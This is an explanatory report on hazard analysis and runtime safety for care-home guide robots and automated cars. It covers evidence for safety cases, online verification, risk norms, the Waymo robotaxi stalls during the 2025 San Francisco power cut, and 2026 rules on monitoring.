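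A developer can satisfy all four requirements and still have an unsafe product. Harper and Caleb-Solly admit that after every practicable reduction, the remaining risk may be too great to accept. They think legislators should decide how much risk is acceptable, since engineering analysis alone cannot settle it. A regulator could be right to keep a guide robot out of care homes if it caused three serious injuries per million journeys, even if its makers had done everything reasonably practicable and nobody could build a safer one.

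### Evidence an assessor should request

In their templates for safety cases, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) use the word "defeaters" for reasons to doubt a claim, such as an untreated hazard, a biased analyst or too little testing. They recommend stating these doubts openly and answering them. An assessor of the guide robot could look for defeaters by asking for the following evidence.

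| Evidence | What the assessor can do with it |
|---|---|
| Each team's hazard list from before the lists were merged, with the matches marked | Recalculate the number missing with stricter matching, and check whether the teams shared training, sources or a language model |
| The log of encounters, with the date and place of each | Count the types seen only once, separately for each home and season |
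| The rules for sorting encounters into types | Repeat the estimate with finer types and see whether the data still look complete |
| The number of trial journeys for each software version, with all incidents and any exclusions | Apply the rule of three, or its equivalent if there were failures, to the version on sale |
| The calculation of total risk | Check that it covers the whole operating domain and accidental departures from it, and see how large an omitted hazard would have to be to exceed the limit |
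| The safety measures the makers rejected, with costs and benefits | Judge whether a competent engineer would have adopted any of them |
| The reason the search stopped, with the hazards found in its last few weeks | Judge whether more searching was still practicable |

The assessor could also ask someone outside the company to write a counter-case, which Bloomfield and colleagues describe as an attempt to refute the claim. For the guide robot, a care worker from a home that took no part in the trials would be a good choice. If the care worker finds a serious new hazard within an hour, the makers stopped too early, whatever their estimates showed.

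## Handling unlisted situations during operation

The guide robot will eventually meet something that is not on its makers' list, however long they search. Because it is impractical for people to list every interaction of a sophisticated robot by hand, Dogramadzi and colleagues concluded that a dependable robot must identify new features itself and develop suitable safety functions for them while it works. They called this online hazard analysis. The robot might need to learn, investigate unfamiliar objects and assess whether interacting with them is safe.

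Dogramadzi and colleagues suggested, as future work, storing ESHA's categories in the robot so that it could extend its designers' analysis. A guide robot that had never encountered oxygen tubing could then class it as a linear obstacle and avoid driving over it. A robot that can't analyse a new hazard can still detect that something is unusual, and then slow down or stop.

### Noticing that something has changed

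The simplest check compares current conditions with the limits of the operational design domain. For each limit, the designers choose a measurement, a threshold with some margin, and a response. The guide robot's camera may mistake a film of detergent for clean tile, but the robot can compare how far its wheels have turned with how far its laser scanner shows it has moved. If the wheels have turned noticeably further, the floor is slippery and the robot should slow down. This works for any slippery substance, including those nobody listed. However, the robot can detect the slip only once it is already on the patch, with a resident beside it.

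Novelty detection looks for situations unlike those in the robot's training data, rather than situations outside its written limits. In a common design, a program turns each camera image into a list of numbers, measures how far the list is from those of the training images, and raises an alarm if the distance exceeds a threshold. A lower threshold catches more new situations but also produces more false alarms.

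Suppose the guide robot still has 200 encounters a day, two of them with new things. A detector that catches 90 per cent of new things and wrongly flags 1 per cent of familiar ones would raise about four alarms a day. About half would be false, and the robot would still miss one new thing every five days.

The detector would also miss the five-condition accident, because the robot has encountered wet floors, children and unsteady residents before, and only the combination is new. Checking for new combinations instead would produce far too many alarms. After 5,000 encounters, the robot would have seen at most 5,000 of its 69,984 states, so at least 92 per cent of them would still count as new.

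### General rules for unfamiliar objects

In *Action Planning for Autonomous Systems with respect to Safety Aspects*, Ertle, Gamrad and colleagues propose giving robots general safety principles that apply to objects nobody has listed. One such principle is that a plastic object close to a heat source is hazardous. A household robot could apply this to a lunchbox and a hotplate even if no analyst had considered the two together. The principles are deliberately too broad, and people can add exceptions later, for instance while supervising the robot's training.

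The robot uses its model of the world to predict which situations its possible actions could lead to. It then checks each situation against the principles and calculates the risk by multiplying the severity of the possible accident by its probability. If it finds no unacceptable risk within the next n actions, it can take any n permitted actions, even badly chosen ones, and remain safe.

The number of possibilities still grows quickly. Ten permitted actions at every step give a million sequences of six actions. But the robot has to consider only what could follow from its present situation, a much smaller problem than the one its designers faced. Ertle and colleagues identify the complexity and completeness of the safety knowledge as the key problems. A guide robot would deal correctly with oxygen tubing, a dog's lead and a headphone cable if someone had thought to give it the principle "never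 pull on anything attached to a person".

### Checking every planned movement

Online verification avoids much of this dependence on knowledge by asking only where things could move. The robot repeats four steps several times a second:

1. It measures the position of every object it can detect.
2. For each object, it calculates the reachable set, meaning every place the object could get to in the next few seconds.
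3. It plans a short movement followed by a stop, and works out the space it would occupy at each moment.
4. If that space does not meet any reachable set before the robot has stopped, it starts the movement. Otherwise, it carries out the stop from the last plan that passed.

Suppose a child is standing in the corridor and could run towards the guide robot at 3 metres per second. The robot takes 0.4 seconds to react and then slows down at 1 metre per second squared, which is gentle enough for a resident leaning on it. A robot moving at v metres per second therefore stops after 0.4 + v seconds and travels 0.4v + v²/2 metres. The clear distance it needs is this stopping distance plus the distance the child could run in the same time. The last row of the table assumes a film of detergent with a friction coefficient of 0.05, which roughly halves the robot's braking.

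| Robot's speed | Floor | Time to stop | Robot travels | Child could run | Clear distance needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 m/s | Dry | 1.2 s | 0.6 m | 3.6 m | 4.2 m |
| 0.4 m/s | Dry | 0.8 s | 0.2 m | 2.4 m | 2.6 m |
| 0.2 m/s | Dry | 0.6 s | 0.1 m | 1.8 m | 1.9 m |
| 0.8 m/s | Detergent | 2.0 s | 1.0 m | 6.1 m | 7.1 m |

If the child is 2.5 metres away and the floor is dry, the robot may travel at up to 0.36 metres per second. The same calculation applies in daylight or darkness, in the corridor or the common room, and to any other object with the same top speed. One check therefore covers many situations, including some that nobody has imagined.

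The check becomes impractical if the robot allows for everything that is physically possible. A child could be hidden behind any open door and run 1.2 metres before the robot reacted, so the robot could never pass an open door in a narrow corridor. Any oncoming car could swerve across the centre line, so a check that allowed for this would keep automated cars off most two-way roads. Designers therefore usually assume that other road users obey certain rules. *From Hazard Analysis to Hazard Mitigation Planning* (Gleirscher and Kugele, 2018) describes work by Rizaldi and Althoff that expresses safe driving policies mathematically and derives control strategies for worst-case braking.

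These assumptions have exceptions. The truck that burst a tyre in Burlington, Ontario, veered into oncoming traffic regardless of what the law required. The check also covers only objects that the robot perceives, so if its sensors miss a sheet of glass, a plan to drive through the glass will pass the check. The check prevents collisions but not other harm, so the resident is protected only because the designers limited the braking.

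### Slowing down where the risk is higher

A robot can also lower its risk by adapting its speed to how often trouble is likely. *A Formal-Methods Approach to Provide Evidence in Automated-Driving Safety Cases* (2022) calls this precautionary safety and combines it with a quantitative risk norm. The more often a vehicle meets pedestrians, the smaller the share of those encounters that may end in an impact:

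permitted share = maximum frequency of impacts ÷ frequency of encounters

Suppose the guide robot is limited to one fall per million journeys, and falls happen only when a child runs into its path. If a child does so on one journey in 1,000, the limit allows one fall per 1,000 such encounters. On a visiting day, when it happens on one journey in 50, the limit allows only one fall per 20,000 encounters, so the robot has to go more slowly.

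Gyllenhammar, de Campos and colleagues, in *A Methodology for Runtime Assessment of the Quantitative Risk Norm for ADSs*, have the vehicle assess its risk while it drives. The vehicle estimates the probability of each harmful consequence from what it perceives, its current abilities, and statistical models of hidden risks and other people's behaviour. It then compares these estimates with the risk norm. If they are too high, it adjusts its speed or its planned emergency response and recalculates until they meet the norm.

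In one case study, a pedestrian steps into the road in front of an automated car. If no vehicle is following, the car may brake harder, which helps it avoid the pedestrian. If a vehicle is close behind, hard braking could cause a rear-end collision, so the car has to rely on a lower speed instead.

A resident leaning on the guide robot limits it in much the same way. Alone, the robot can brake at 2.5 metres per second squared, so it could travel at 1 metre per second and still stop within 60 centimetres. With a resident leaning on it, it can brake at only 1 metre per second squared, so it could travel at only 0.77 metres per second to stop in the same distance.

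This method partly answers Warg and colleagues' objection that a single exposure rating has to cover all times and places. But the case study has only one triggering event and two kinds of loss, and the calculation depends on accurate statistics. If the guide robot's data did not show that it was a visiting day, the calculation would permit 20 times too many falls. The calculation would also leave out any kind of loss that nobody had included, such as tubing pulled off a resident.

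### Stopping when nothing else works

When the other measures fail, the usual fallback is to stop. Gleirscher and Kugele set the more careful goal that the vehicle can always reach the "safest possible state" for its current situation. That may mean an immediate stop after a critical failure, or continuing with reduced abilities after a less serious one.

Gleirscher and Kugele model each hazard as inactive, active, mitigated in one of several ways, or having already contributed to an accident. Planning software looks for actions that move the vehicle towards a safer combination of these phases. Even with only one way to mitigate each hazard, ten hazards have 4¹⁰, or about a million, combinations, so they propose grouping equivalent ones. Their approach is meant to cover only hazards that somebody has identified, so the planner still depends on the earlier analysis.

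Stopping also carries risks. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025) criticises German rules that seem to demand no risk at all, since even a "risk minimal state" leaves some. A guide robot that stops in a lift doorway may trap a resident who cannot walk without it. If every robot in the building stops at once, they may also block staff coming to help.

### The San Francisco power cut

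Waymo's robotaxis had a similar problem on 20 December 2025, when a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. In a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), Waymo (2026) explained that its cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. In some cases, a car first requests confirmation from a person on the company's remote assistance team and waits for the answer before proceeding.

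The company had introduced these requests as a precaution early in its deployment. At a hearing recorded in CPUC's *Prehearing Conference* (2026), its lawyer said the strategy had worked in earlier, smaller outages. It also worked at first on 20 December, when signals began to fail at about noon and the cars had no notable trouble with them for several hours.

At about 5 pm, requests rose well above the usual volume and answers slowed. Some cars waited at dark junctions and added to the congestion. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) reports that the mayor texted Waymo's chief executive at 5:46 pm that a Waymo car was blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm.

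A queue can grow this suddenly because a backlog builds once requests arrive faster than people can answer them. Suppose a team can answer 20 requests a minute. If 18 arrive each minute, cars seldom wait long, but if 25 arrive, the backlog grows by five every minute. After an hour, 300 cars are waiting and a new request waits 15 minutes for an answer. The Voice of San Francisco, a local news site, reports that Waymo had about 70 remote assistants, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines, but the company declined to tell the city how many cars there were for each assistant.

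Waymo's filing reports 829 cars in the affected area between noon and 11 pm and 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. Not all of these stops involved dark signals, and the cars resumed driving by themselves after more than 96 per cent of them. Waymo says in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Even if every long stop had happened at a dark signal, most crossings would have been made without one.

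The consequences were still serious. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that people had to retrieve Waymo cars at least 63 times. At least three cars hindered the emergency services. One ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes, and cars blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the power cut. SFCTA also describes more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but it seems to have counted stops rather than cars. City staff called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times and once spent 53 minutes on hold.

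Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the outage also knocked out mobile networks, which would have made it harder for cars to contact their assistants. Waymo does not give this as a cause in its filing. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the problem appeared to be an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars.

A hazard analysis of a single car could easily have missed this problem. Waymo had identified dark traffic signals as a hazard and planned for them, and the plan worked for one car at a time. But it relied on remote assistants shared by the whole fleet, and the power cut made many cars need them at once. The outage also affected Waymo's own facilities, so the company had started recalling some cars at about 3 pm. Adding weather, road users or faults to a table of one car's situations would not reveal the problem,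 because none of these factors covers what the other cars are doing. An analyst using STPA would have had a better chance of finding it, because the remote assistants belong in the control structure and STPA prompts the analyst to consider whether each of their commands could come too late.

Waymo added an internal alert that goes off when requests about dark signals suddenly increase, so that staff can act sooner. It can now mark a region as having a blackout, which gives the cars enough context to make fewer requests. The company also told the city that it had given its hotline staff more training and introduced a system for ranking urgent problems.

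### Returning field reports to the hazard list

An incident helps future analysis only if somebody turns it into a new entry. For the guide robot, the steps could be:

1. The robot saves its sensor data from shortly before and after every alarm, unplanned stop, fall or near miss.
2. The makers restrict the robot's domain at once if the event could happen again before they understand it.
3. An analyst checks whether the event is a new example of a known category or needs a new category, factor or value.
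4. The team looks for other events with the same underlying cause and writes requirements for all of them.
5. The team tests the changes in combination with the existing factors, then lifts the restriction if the results support it.

The fourth step is probably the hardest. A team at Waymo could have filed the December outage under "dark traffic signals" or under "many cars needing help at once". The two changes to how Waymo handles dark signals fit the first description. But ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) describes an event that fits only the second. After the fireworks, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in heavy traffic in the Presidio, and some ran out of power and needed towing. An alert that counts requests about dark signals would not have helped these cars.

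After the outage, Koopman similarly argued in Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) that regulators should respond to a mishandled blackout by requiring proof that the company can also handle an earthquake. In the same article, Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, called for federal rules to ensure backup remote operations after a catastrophic failure.

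Waymo has since taken stricter precautions against bad weather than the limits it set after the spring floods. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026), several cars stalled during heavy rain in November and the company halted service for a day. The following week, it suspended its Bay Area service before the next storms arrived. Suspending service avoids the situations cars would face in a storm, whether or not analysts foresaw them, but leaves riders without the service.

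A fix can also be too narrow, or at least fail to satisfy a regulator. In November, after Waymo had updated its software for construction zones, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred its cars from the state's freeways because of incidents involving emergency vehicles and construction sites. Some of these incidents may have happened before the update. After the ban, Waymo suspended freeway driving in every state.

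### What monitoring rules require in 2026

Makers might not report incidents to outsiders unless they have to. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) collects quarterly data from companies that carry passengers in driverless cars. Reported exposure grew quickly, from under 10,000 miles in a three-month period in 2022 to more than two million in the period ending in May 2024. Since a decision in November 2024, CPUC has defined a "stoppage event" as a stop of at least 120 seconds in which the car cannot proceed without outside help.

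This measure matters because a car standing at a dark junction may never crash, so crash reports alone would have missed most of December's problem. It does not count a car that blocks an ambulance for 90 seconds, however, and Waymo objects that only a manual review can establish whether a stopped car needed help. At the January hearing, Waymo also claimed that the number of stops was confidential. It released the figure three weeks later but reserved the right to keep such data secret in its quarterly reports, which would prevent other developers from learning from it.

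On 24 June 2026, the United Nations adopted its first global regulations for automated driving. According to UN News (2026), manufacturers must have an audited safety management system for the product's whole life, and must continuously monitor and report how their vehicles perform on the road. The rules put more weight on safety management, the safety case and in-service monitoring, according to Japan's representative in a meeting report reproduced by GlobalAutoRegs, and this emphasis suits open environments.

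These rules take effect in January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). Mondaq's *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* describes two parallel instruments. UN Regulation 185 is binding in places that approve vehicles before sale, such as the European Union and Japan. Global Technical Regulation 26 covers countries including the United States, Canada and China, which must each decide whether and how to adopt it.

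Mondaq also lists a ban on self-modifying AI among the requirements. A car that developed its own safety functions on the road, as Dogramadzi and colleagues imagined for robots, would probably break this rule. A car that followed the rule could still detect something new and respond cautiously, but its manufacturer would have to analyse the event and update the software. This is slower than learning on the spot, but it lets engineers check that a response to one hazard does not create another.

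The driving rules do not cover a care-home robot. Its makers could write similar duties into their contracts, for example by asking each home to report every fall, every near miss and every stop that left a resident without support.
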